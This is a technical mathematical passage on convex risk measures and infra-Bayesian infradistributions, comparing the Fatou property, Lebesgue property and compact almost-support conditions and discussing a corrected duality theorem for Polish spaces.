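Only the converse, that attainment implies compactness, needs separability. For coherent risk measures, Delbaen had derived it from James' theorem, which says that a weakly closed, bounded set in a Banach space is weakly compact if every continuous linear functional attains its infimum on the set. The convex case required a variant of James' theorem, and Jouini and colleagues credit its proof to Orihuela.

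Relative entropy satisfies all five conditions. If H(Q|P) ≤ c, the probability under Q that the density dQ/dP exceeds K is at most (c + 1/e)/log K, because x log x is never below −1/e. This bound is the same for every Q with H(Q|P) ≤ c and tends to 0 as K grows, so the densities are uniformly integrable. Föllmer and colleagues point out that the same holds for every penalty E_P[g(dQ/dP)] with g growing faster than linearly.

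### When the distribution alone determines the risk

Many risk measures used in practice, such as average value at risk and the entropic risk measure, are law-invariant, meaning that they depend only on the distribution of the payoff under P. Jouini and colleagues show that every law-invariant convex risk measure on bounded payoffs has the Fatou property if the probability space is atomless and standard. A space is atomless if every event of positive probability can be split into two events of smaller positive probability, and an atomless space is standard if it is equivalent, up to null sets, to [0, 1] with the uniform distribution. Svindland (2010), in *Continuity Properties of Law-Invariant (Quasi-)Convex Risk Functions on L∞*, shows that the space need not be standard and that measures with bounded densities are enough for the representation.

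The main step is to show that replacing a payoff with its average never lowers its value. Let P be uniform on [0, 1] and let f(x) = x. If we cut the interval into four equal parts and rearrange them in all 24 possible orders, each rearranged payoff has the same distribution as f and therefore the same value. The average of the 24 payoffs lies between 0.375 and 0.625, and because h is concave, the value of this average is at least h(f). With n parts, the average is within 1/(2n) of 0.5, so the Lipschitz bound gives h(0.5) ≥ h(f) as n grows to infinity. The same argument works within each cell of a finite partition, and for any bounded payoff.

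This gives a short proof of the Fatou property. Suppose that bounded payoffs fₙ converge to f almost surely. Fix ε > 0 and divide X into finitely many cells on each of which f varies by at most ε. Averaging fₙ over each cell gives a payoff with value at least h(fₙ). There are only finitely many cells, so these averaged payoffs converge uniformly to the averaged version of f, which differs from f by at most ε. Hence lim sup h(fₙ) ≤ h(f) + ε for every ε > 0.

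The result fails if P has atoms. For example, let P(k) = 2/3^k on the natural numbers. Different sets of numbers have different probabilities, so two payoffs with the same distribution must be equal. Every functional is then law-invariant, including the lower limit, which does not have the Fatou property.

Law invariance does not imply the Lebesgue property either. The essential minimum of f, the largest number that f falls below with probability 0, is law-invariant. But on an atomless space it lacks the Lebesgue property, because its penalty is 0 for every measure with a density, and these measures are not uniformly integrable.

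For unbounded payoffs, law invariance implies the Fatou property only on some spaces. *Automatic Fatou property of law-invariant risk measures* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) characterises the spaces on which every law-invariant coherent risk measure has the property at each payoff whose extreme losses vanish in norm.

### Without a reference measure

Infra-Bayesian theory has no reference measure, and its typical hypotheses do not allow one. One example is the hypothesis that every other bit of an infinite sequence is 0, with nothing known about the remaining bits. The corresponding set contains a point mass for each of uncountably many sequences. If all these point masses had densities relative to a single probability measure P, P would have to give each of these sequences positive probability, but a probability measure can do this for only countably many.

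The same problem arises in finance when investors do not agree on which events are impossible. The Fatou property is then defined using convergence at every outcome. *On σ−additive robust representation of convex risk measures for unbounded financial positions* (Krätschmer, 2007) shows that it remains necessary for a representation by countably additive measures but is no longer sufficient in general. It is sufficient if X is countable, because we can then choose a P that gives every outcome positive probability, which makes convergence at every outcome the same as almost sure convergence.

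Delbaen (2022), in *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces*, uses an example on [0, 1] that fails badly. A set is meagre if countably many closed sets that contain no interval cover it. The rational numbers are meagre, while Baire's theorem implies that the whole interval is not. Let

h(f) = the supremum of all a for which { x : f(x) ≤ a } is meagre.

This is the infimum of f if we ignore its values on meagre sets. It has the Fatou property because a countable union of meagre sets is meagre, so values on the union of the exceptional sets of countably many payoffs fₙ do not affect h.

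But no countably additive probability measure Q has a finite penalty. Every such Q assigns probability 1 to some meagre set M. To construct M when single points have probability 0, cover the rational numbers with open sets of total probability less than 1/n. The complement of this cover is a closed set that contains no interval and has probability above 1 − 1/n, and M is the union of these complements over all n. If some points have positive probability, we can add them to M, which stays meagre because there are at most countably many of them. A payoff of −t on M and 0 elsewhere has value 0 under h and expectation −t under Q. Since t can be arbitrarily large, the penalty of Q is infinite.

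One could strengthen the Fatou property by requiring it for nets, which are families of payoffs indexed by a more general ordering than the natural numbers. Krätschmer proves that this stronger property is sufficient for bounded payoffs if some countably additive measure has a finite penalty and if the limit of any net of payoffs with a common bound is itself a payoff. The measurable payoffs on [0, 1] fail the second condition, because every bounded function on [0, 1], measurable or not, is the limit of such a net. The stronger property also excludes ordinary expectations, such as the one under the uniform distribution P on [0, 1]. For each finite set F of outcomes, let f_F be the payoff that is 0 on F and 1 elsewhere. As F grows, the net of payoffs f_F converges to 0 at every outcome, but E_P[f_F] is always 1.

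Continuity from below does not have this problem. Krätschmer shows, for all bounded measurable payoffs and without a reference measure, that it holds exactly when, for every payoff, some countably additive measure attains the infimum. But this is a strong requirement, and it excludes the functional that assigns each bounded payoff on the natural numbers its infimum.

### Why compact spaces need no extra condition

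On a compact space with continuous payoffs, the difficulty disappears. Suppose that continuous payoffs fₙ decrease to a continuous payoff f at every outcome. By Dini's theorem, the largest value of fₙ − f tends to 0. The proof is the compactness argument used earlier for the Riesz theorem. Convergence is therefore uniform, and the Lipschitz condition gives

|h(fₙ) − h(f)| ≤ L · max (fₙ − f) → 0.

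The same argument works for increasing sequences, so every infradistribution on a compact space is continuous from above and from below. The argument does not use cash additivity, and in the version with payoffs in [0, 1], uniform continuity can replace the Lipschitz condition. In a more general setting, Krätschmer also uses Dini's theorem to show that continuity from below holds automatically for continuous payoffs on compact spaces.

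The Riesz theorem provides the countably additive measures. The full Fatou property then follows by dominated convergence, because each pair (m, b) in H satisfies

lim sup h(fₙ) ≤ lim m(fₙ) + b = m(f) + b.

Infra-Bayesian theory on a compact space therefore has the Fatou property without assuming it.

The Lebesgue property can fail for sequences that are not monotone. On [0, 1], let h(f) = min f, and let fₙ be 0 except for a downward spike that reaches −1 at 1/n. If the spike's width is at most 1/n², then fₙ tends to 0 at every outcome, including 0. But h(fₙ) = −1 for every n, while h(0) = 0. With measurable payoffs, continuity from below would rule this out, because the infimum of fₙ, fₙ₊₁, fₙ₊₂, … is also a payoff, and these infima increase to 0. Here payoffs must be continuous and these infima are not, so continuity from below does not apply to them.

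Whether the infimum is attained also depends on the class of payoffs. For a continuous f on [0, 1], a point mass at any minimizer of f attains min f. The discontinuous payoff that equals x for x > 0 and 1 at x = 0 has infimum 0, but no countably additive probability measure gives it expectation 0.

Restricting the theory to continuous payoffs thus avoids the problem that the Fatou property solves, but it loses some information. For example, three functionals on [0, 1] agree on all continuous payoffs but differ on discontinuous ones. M is a meagre set of probability 1 under the uniform distribution.

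| Payoff | Infimum | Essential minimum under the uniform distribution | Infimum ignoring meagre sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any continuous f | min f | min f | min f |
| 1 on the irrational numbers, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 on M, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three functionals define the same infradistribution. Its set H also assigns a value to each discontinuous payoff f, namely the infimum of m(f) + b over the pairs (m, b) in H, which here equals the ordinary infimum of f. Delbaen shows that, for cash-additive functionals, this kind of extension has the Fatou property but need not be the only one that does.

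### Why closedness of H is not a substitute

The one explicit closedness condition on an infradistribution is that H is closed. This condition and the Fatou property both concern limits, but they apply to different sides of the duality. For a cash-additive h, closedness of H means that the penalty α_min is lower semicontinuous as a function of the measure, while the Fatou property is a semicontinuity condition on h as a function of the payoff.

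The duality formula constructs a set from h by intersecting closed half-spaces, so the set is closed whether or not h has the Fatou property. If h is the lower limit on the natural numbers and m must be countably additive, the formula gives the empty set, which is closed.

H can also be non-empty and closed but still give the wrong values. On the natural numbers with P(k) = 2^(−k), let

h(f) = min { E_P[f], lim inf f(k) }.

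The finitely additive measures that represent h are the mixtures of P with measures that give every finite set probability 0. P is the only countably additive one among them, so

H = { (P, b) : b ≥ 0 }.

This set is closed, convex and upper complete, but the infimum over it is E_P[f] instead of h(f). For example, the payoff f that is 1 at k = 1 and 0 elsewhere has expectation ½, but h(f) = 0.

Checking the Fatou property reveals the error, because h fails it. Let fₙ be 1 at k = 1 and on all numbers above n, and 0 elsewhere. For n ≥ 1, fₙ has lower limit 1 and expectation ½ + 2^(−n), so h(fₙ) = ½ + 2^(−n). As n grows, fₙ decreases to the payoff that is 1 only at k = 1. The value of h at that payoff is 0, but h(fₙ) tends to ½.

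Closedness is not necessary for the Fatou property either. Any non-empty set of countably additive a-measures gives a functional with the Fatou property, provided its infimum is finite, because dominated convergence applies to each pair separately. Closedness only helps select one of the many sets that represent the same h, whereas the Fatou property concerns whether countably additive measures suffice to represent h.

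Every bounded payoff on the natural numbers is continuous, so restricting the theory to continuous payoffs does not exclude the lower limit. The lower limit is also increasing, concave, normalised and Lipschitz with constant 1, so compact almost-support is the only remaining condition that can exclude it.

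## Do the compactness conditions match when the outcome space is not compact?

For any single probability measure on a Polish space and any ε > 0, some compact set contains all but ε of the mass. This is why no probability distribution on the whole real line is uniform. Infra-Bayesian theory extends the property from one measure to a whole infradistribution. A functional h has compact almost-support if, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C such that

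|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε‖f − g‖ for all payoffs f and g that agree on C.

Suppose the outcomes are 0, 1, 2, … and P(k) = 2^(−(k+1)). If h is the expectation under P, the set {0, …, 9} is large enough for ε = 0.001, because the numbers from 10 upwards have total probability 1/1024. The lower limit does not have compact almost-support, because compact sets of natural numbers are finite, and raising a payoff from 0 to 1 outside any finite set raises its lower limit by 1.

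The counterpart of compact almost-support for the set H is projected compactness, which requires the measures in H to lie in a single compact set of measures. By Prokhorov's theorem, extended to measures of any mass, this means that the masses have an upper bound and that, for every ε > 0, there is a compact set C of outcomes such that each measure has mass at most ε outside C. The bound on the masses corresponds to the Lipschitz condition, and the condition on C corresponds to compact almost-support.

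Finance also has a compactness condition, but it is weaker. None of the works discussed here compares the two, so we derive the comparison from the definitions.

### Tightness of the whole domain

Suppose h is cash additive, h(0) = 0, and countably additive probability measures represent h. Then h has compact almost-support exactly when the domain of α_min, the set of measures with finite penalty, is tight.

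One direction is short. Suppose that every Q in the domain gives probability at most ε to the outcomes outside C. If f and g agree on C, then

E_Q[f] + α_min(Q) ≤ E_Q[g] + α_min(Q) + ε‖f − g‖.

Taking the infimum over Q gives h(f) ≤ h(g) + ε‖f − g‖, and exchanging f and g gives the other half.

For the converse, let C be the compact set that belongs to ε, and let g be a continuous function with values between 0 and 1 that is 0 on C. For t > 0, the payoff −tg is a loss of up to t that occurs only outside C. It agrees with the payoff 0 on C, so h(−tg) ≥ −εt. Choosing f = −tg in the supremum that defines the minimal penalty gives

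α_min(Q) ≥ h(−tg) + tE_Q[g] ≥ t(E_Q[g] − ε).

Dividing by t and rearranging gives

E_Q[g] ≤ ε + α_min(Q)/t.

If α_min(Q) is finite, the last term vanishes as t grows, so E_Q[g] ≤ ε. Let g be the smaller of 1 and n times the distance to C. As n grows, g increases to 1 at every outcome outside C, so Q gives those outcomes probability at most ε. The same C works for every Q in the domain, so the domain is tight.

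The proof depends on letting the loss grow without limit. The expected loss is proportional to t while the penalty stays fixed, so any finite penalty becomes negligible when t is large enough. For an a-measure (m, b) of any mass, the same steps give m(g) ≤ ε + b/t, and b/t tends to 0 as t grows.

### A compact set for each level of the penalty

In finance, the corresponding requirement is that, for every c, the measures with α_min(Q) ≤ c form a tight set. The compact sets used to show tightness may grow with c.

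The Lebesgue property implies this requirement because it makes the densities of these measures uniformly integrable, and on a Polish space the outcomes outside a large enough compact set have arbitrarily small P-probability.

The requirement can also be stated in terms of h. It holds exactly when, for every bound r and every ε > 0, there is a compact set C such that h assigns values within ε of each other to any two payoffs that lie between −r and r and agree on C. Tightness implies this condition. Measures with penalties above 2r don't affect the value h assigns to such payoffs. If the remaining measures all give probability at most ε/(2r) to the outcomes outside C, then changing a payoff there, while keeping it between −r and r, changes its expectation under each of them by at most ε.

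Conversely, choose a loss size t and let C be the compact set for r = t and ε = 1. The test payoff −tg now has value at least −1, so

E_Q[g] ≤ (1 + α_min(Q))/t.

For every measure Q with α_min(Q) ≤ c, the right side is at most (1 + c)/t, which we can make arbitrarily small by taking t large. But C depends on t, so we cannot fix C and then let t grow, which is what the earlier proof did. The two conditions therefore differ only in whether one compact set must work for payoffs of every size.

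For coherent risk measures, the compactness conditions are the same. The minimal penalty α_min takes only the values 0 and infinity, so for every c ≥ 0, the measures Q with α_min(Q) ≤ c make up the whole domain of α_min.

Tightness at each level does not imply the Lebesgue property for discontinuous payoffs. For example, every set of measures on the compact interval [0, 1] is tight, but the essential minimum under the uniform distribution lacks the Lebesgue property. On the natural numbers, where every bounded payoff is continuous, the two properties coincide for functionals represented by countably additive measures.

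### The entropic functional falls between the conditions

With P(k) = 2^(−(k+1)) on the natural numbers, let

h(f) = −log E_P[e^(−f)].

A position that loses t if k ≥ 10 and nothing otherwise has value −log(1 + (e^t − 1)/1024).

| Loss t if k ≥ 10 | Value of the position | Fall in value per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 5 | −0.134 | 0.027 |
| 10 | −3.11 | 0.311 |
| 100 | −93.07 | 0.931 |
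| 1,000 | −993.07 | 0.993 |

Compact almost-support requires a finite set that keeps the last column below ε for losses of every size. The set {0, …, 9} fails, and larger finite sets also fail, but at larger losses. If the loss occurs for k ≥ n instead, the value is about −(t − n log 2) once t is well above n log 2, so the ratio still tends to 1 as t grows.

The measures responsible are easy to identify. Let Pₙ be P conditioned on k ≥ n. Its density relative to P is 2^n on those numbers and 0 below, so its penalty is

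H(Pₙ|P) = log 2^n = n log 2.

Every Pₙ has a finite penalty, but any finite set of outcomes has probability 0 under Pₙ once n is large enough. The domain is therefore not tight. In the table, P₁₀ has an expected loss of 100 and a penalty of 6.93, so the loss minus the penalty is 93.07.

At each level of the penalty, however, the measures are tight. Suppose that H(Q|P) ≤ c and let q be the probability that Q gives to k ≥ n. Merging all outcomes into the two events k < n and k ≥ n cannot raise relative entropy, so

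q log(q/2^(−n)) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − 2^(−n))) ≤ c.

The left side is at least qn log 2 − log 2, which gives

q ≤ (1 + c/log 2)/n.

For c = 1 the bound is about 2.44/n, so 245 outcomes are enough to contain 99 per cent of the mass of every such Q. For c = 10 the bound guarantees this with 1,543 outcomes.

The entropic functional thus has the Lebesgue property but is not an infradistribution under the 2020 definition for Polish spaces. The same holds on other Polish spaces if P, like a normal distribution, gives every compact set probability less than 1. For any compact set, P conditioned on the outcomes outside it then has finite relative entropy with respect to P. The entropic functional therefore has compact almost-support only if some compact set has probability 1 under P.

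The exclusion depends entirely on allowing payoffs of unlimited size. For a payoff f with values in [0, 1], the minimising measure has density e^(−f)/E_P[e^(−f)], which is at most e. It therefore gives the numbers from n upwards probability at most e · 2^(−n), so h satisfies the original condition for payoffs in this range.

We can also make the functional pass on the full range by setting the penalty to infinity for every Q with a density above 100 and leaving it as relative entropy otherwise. This makes the domain tight, because every remaining Q gives the numbers from n upwards probability at most 100 · 2^(−n). The altered functional agrees with the entropic one for every payoff whose highest and lowest values differ by at most log 100 ≈ 4.6, but can be less cautious when they differ by more.

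### What happens to very large positions

The stronger condition has a simple form in terms of positions scaled up without limit. Let

h_∞(f) = lim h(tf)/t as t → ∞.

If h is concave and h(0) = 0, the ratio h(tf)/t never increases with t, and the Lipschitz condition bounds it from below, so the limit exists. In the table above, the ratio for a loss at k ≥ 10 falls from −0.0017 towards −1.

For a cash-additive h, we can calculate the limit from the penalty:

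h(tf)/t = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α_min(Q)/t }.

Penalties are non-negative, so the right side is never below the infimum of E_Q[f] over the domain. For each Q in the domain, α_min(Q)/t tends to 0, so the limit is no greater than E_Q[f]. Hence

h_∞(f) = inf { E_Q[f] : α_min(Q) < ∞ }.

This is a coherent risk measure in utility form. It keeps the list of possible models but ignores how seriously one takes each of them. By the tightness proof, h has compact almost-support exactly when h_∞ does, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C with

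h_∞(−g) ≥ −ε for every continuous g with values between 0 and 1 that is 0 on C.

The financial condition limits how much distant outcomes can matter for positions of a given size. The original infra-Bayesian condition applies the same limit to h_∞, and so to positions of every size at once. For the entropic functional on the natural numbers, h_∞(f) is the infimum of f, and this infimum functional has no compact almost-support. If densities are capped at 100, h_∞ is instead average value at risk at level 0.01.

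Without cash additivity, h_∞(f) is the infimum of m(f) over all measures m that occur in H. This extends the earlier limits from sure gains and losses to every payoff.

### Duality for bounded continuous payoffs

So far we have assumed that countably additive measures represent h. Delbaen proves that they do for continuous payoffs on a Polish space if h is concave, cash-additive and continuous from above. Continuity from above here means that h(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever continuous payoffs fₙ decrease pointwise to a continuous limit f. The theorem needs no reference measure, so the functional that ignores meagre sets, which is a counterexample to the corresponding claim for measurable payoffs, is not a counterexample here.

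As an example, suppose the outcome space is the natural numbers. Adding a point ∞ makes it compact. The proof first considers payoffs f(k) that converge as k grows, since these extend continuously to ∞. On the enlarged space, the Riesz theorem provides countably additive measures, but some of them may give ∞ positive probability. Let E be the set of pairs (μ, s) for which s is at least the penalty of μ. Delbaen shows that the pairs whose measures give ∞ probability 0 are dense in E.

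Suppose that, for some ε > 0, the pairs with μ(∞) < ε are not dense in E. Then a separating hyperplane gives an unacceptable payoff f whose value is at least 0 under every pair with μ(∞) < ε. Let fₙ be f plus ‖f‖/ε at ∞ and at every natural number from n upwards. The value of fₙ is also at least 0 under the pairs with μ(∞) ≥ ε, so fₙ is acceptable for every n. As n grows, fₙ decreases to f at every natural number, so continuity from above makes f acceptable, which is a contradiction. The pairs with μ(∞) < ε are therefore dense in E for every ε > 0, and applying Baire's theorem with ε = 1, ½, ⅓, … shows that the pairs with μ(∞) = 0 are dense too.

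A payoff that does not converge is the limit of a decreasing sequence of convergent payoffs. To get the nth payoff in such a sequence, we can replace all the original payoff's values from n onwards with their supremum. For a general Polish space, Delbaen embeds the space in a compact metric space and repeats the argument for countably many compact sets of added points.

In *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b* (2022), Nendel notes that the question had been open for almost a decade. Nendel's own proof does not add points or use cash additivity. It also identifies the topology on payoffs that produces the right slopes. In this mixed topology, a sequence of payoffs converges if the payoffs have a common bound and converge uniformly on every compact set.

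| Topology on bounded continuous payoffs | When payoffs fₙ converge to 0 | Continuous linear functionals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence on compact sets | The largest absolute value on each compact set tends to 0 | Signed measures concentrated on a compact set |
| Mixed topology | The same, and the payoffs have a common bound | All finite, countably additive signed measures |
| Supremum norm | The largest absolute value on the whole space tends to 0 | These measures and, on non-compact spaces, others that are only finitely additive |

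Two sequences of payoffs on the natural numbers show why the middle row is right. The payoff that is 1 from n upwards and 0 below tends to 0 in the mixed topology, as does its expectation under P, but it does not tend to 0 in the supremum norm. The payoff that is 4^n from n upwards and 0 below tends to 0 uniformly on compact sets, but its expectation under P is 4^n · 2^(−n) = 2^n, so the common bound is needed to exclude this sequence.

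Nendel's results are for convex functionals, so continuity from above and from below exchange places when we apply them to h. For an increasing, concave h that is finite on all bounded continuous payoffs, they become:

- Countably additive non-negative measures with constants represent h exactly when h is continuous from above, or equivalently upper semicontinuous in the mixed topology.
- h is continuous in the mixed topology exactly when it is continuous from below. This also means that for every r and every ε > 0 there are a compact set C and a number M such that |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ M · max over C of |f − g| + ε for all payoffs f and g between −r and r.

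Continuity from below is the stronger of the two properties. If fₙ decreases to f, then 2f − fₙ increases to f, and concavity gives

h(fₙ) − h(f) ≤ h(f) − h(2f − fₙ).

The right side tends to 0 if h is continuous from below, so h is also continuous from above.

When f and g agree on C, the term with M vanishes, leaving the version of compact almost-support in which C may depend on r. For a cash-additive h, continuity from below therefore means that the set of measures at every level of α_min is tight. Delbaen remarks that continuity along increasing sequences implies "some kind of compactness" but does not say which kind.

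### Compactness from penalties and from markets

*Duality formulas for robust pricing and hedging in discrete time* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2017) obtains compactness from assumptions about penalties or markets. It considers a trader who knows which price paths are possible but not their probabilities. In utility form, h(f) is the largest amount that the holder of f can withdraw now and still reach an acceptable position by trading. Payoffs may be unbounded but must not exceed a multiple of a fixed continuous function Z ≥ 1 for which every set { Z ≤ z } is compact.

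Their main assumption is that for every n there is a z such that the trader can either obtain n · max { Z − z, 0 } at a cost of at most 1/n or accept the position 1/n − n · max { Z − z, 0 }. With a single stock of price S and Z = 1 + S, for example, it is enough that the market sells call options with high exercise prices arbitrarily cheaply. For every Q, this implies

E_Q[max { Z − z, 0 }] ≤ 1/n² + α_min(Q)/n.

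The inequality has the same form as E_Q[g] ≤ ε + α_min(Q)/t. But z can grow with n, so the inequality makes the set of measures at each penalty level tight without making the whole domain tight. Under this assumption and a no-arbitrage condition, Cheridito and colleagues prove that for every continuous payoff in their class, some countably additive measure attains the infimum.

The assumption also holds if large values of Z are costly enough under the penalty that defines acceptability. They require α(Q) ≥ E_Q[β(Z)], where β is an increasing function that grows faster than linearly. On the natural numbers, for instance, the penalty α(Q) = E_Q[k²] meets this requirement with Z(k) = 1 + k. Without any trading, it gives

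h(f) = inf over k of { f(k) + k² }.

A loss of up to 100 that occurs only for k ≥ 10 does not change the value of h, but a loss of 1,000 on the same outcomes lowers it by 900. As with the entropic functional, the fall in value per unit of loss tends to 1 as the loss grows, so h lacks compact almost-support in the original sense. Each measure with penalty at most c assigns probability at most c/n² to k ≥ n, so these measures form a tight set.

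The conclusion is much stronger when payoffs can grow at any rate. Delbaen shows, without assuming continuity, that if a coherent functional assigns a finite value to every continuous payoff, bounded or not, then measures concentrated on a single compact set represent it. This is easy to prove on the natural numbers. If no finite set were enough, infinitely many numbers k would each have positive probability under some representing measure Qₖ. A payoff of −k/Qₖ(k) at each of these numbers and 0 elsewhere would have expectation at most −k under Qₖ for each such k, so the functional could not assign it a finite value.

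### The correction to the infra-Bayesian theorem

The proof of the duality theorem for infradistributions on Polish spaces applied the Fenchel–Moreau theorem with the supremum norm and treated every continuous linear functional as a signed measure. Not every such functional is a signed measure when the space is not compact. Diffractor noticed the mistake because a-measures cannot represent the lower limit on the natural numbers.

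The theorem itself survives, though, because it also assumes compact almost-support. Suppose that L is an increasing linear functional, continuous in the supremum norm, and that L(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f. The argument with ever larger losses gives L(g) ≤ ε for every continuous g between 0 and 1 that is 0 on C. Now let payoffs fₙ decrease to 0. By Dini's theorem, fₙ ≤ ε on C for large n, so the part of fₙ above ε is 0 on C. Therefore

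L(fₙ) ≤ εL(1) + ε‖f₁‖,

and L(fₙ) tends to 0. As in the Riesz theorem, this continuity makes L an integral against a countably additive measure. Compact almost-support thus removes all the slopes that the published proof had overlooked.

Diffractor's repair replaces the norm topology with the "strict" topology, also called the mixed topology. A functional that is increasing, concave, Lipschitz with constant 1 and non-negative at 0 has a representation by a-measures exactly when it is continuous along decreasing families of payoffs. Nendel's theorem shows that it is enough to check continuity along decreasing sequences. The new definition requires continuity in the strict topology, drops the normalisation h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and admits one additional functional, which assigns every payoff the value ∞.

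For the finite functionals, Diffractor proves that strict continuity is equivalent to several other conditions. One is a weaker form of compact almost-support, in which the compact set may depend on a bound for the payoffs. Diffractor recalls that this dependence would have looked like "an unmotivated hack" when the original condition was written. Another condition is that there is a representation by a-measures in which, for every c, some compact set contains the measures of all minimal points with constant at most c. For a cash-additive h with h(0) = 0, those constants are the minimal penalties, so this last condition is the financial condition.

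The revised definition therefore admits the entropic functional. A direct calculation confirms this. If f and g have values between −r and r and agree on {0, …, n − 1}, then

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ log(1 + 2^(−n)(e^(2r) − 1)).

Ten outcomes are enough to keep the difference below 0.01 for r = 1, 36 are enough for r = 10, and 296 are enough for r = 100. Some finite set works for each r, but no single finite set works for every r.

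Nendel also proves that an increasing functional is continuous in the strict topology if it preserves the limits of all convergent sequences. Diffractor had worried that this might fail because the strict topology is so large. One of the equivalent conditions on Diffractor's list requires both continuity along sequences and a representation by a-measures, and Nendel's result makes the second requirement unnecessary.

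The change in definition also affects which infradistributions count as close. The original metric for Polish spaces takes the largest value of

|h(f) − k(f)| / max { 1, Lip(f), ‖f‖ },

where h and k are the two functionals and Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f as a function on X. The revised metric has ‖f‖² in place of ‖f‖, though Diffractor notes that any power above 1 would do.

Conditioning P on k < n gives entropic functionals that have compact almost-support even in the original sense. These functionals assign the value 0 to a loss of t that occurs only when k ≥ n, while the full entropic functional assigns it about −(t − n log 2) when t is large. The difference divided by t tends to 1 as t grows, for every n, so the conditioned functionals do not approach the full one in the original metric. The difference divided by t² is never more than about 1/(4n log 2), or 0.036 for n = 10.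 A similar bound, also proportional to 1/n, holds for all other payoffs. In the revised metric, the entropic functional is therefore a limit of functionals that the original definition admits.

The following table compares four functionals on the natural numbers, with P(k) = 2^(−(k+1)) where the functional needs a reference measure.

| | Average value at risk, level 0.01 | Entropic | Infimum | Lower limit |
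|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatou property | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lebesgue property | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compact almost-support, revised | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Compact almost-support, original | Yes | No | No | No |
| h_∞, the limit of h(tf)/t | The same functional | Infimum | The same functional | The same functional |

The infimum, which represents complete ignorance about a natural number, fails both versions of compact almost-support although the point masses represent it. Any penalty that grows without bound, however slowly, is enough to satisfy the revised version. If a₀ = 0 and the non-negative numbers aₖ tend to infinity, then

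h(f) = inf over k of { f(k) + aₖ }

is continuous in the strict topology, because for payoffs between −r and r only the finitely many outcomes with aₖ ≤ 2r can matter. With aₖ = k/1000 and r = 1, for example, these are the numbers up to 2,000.
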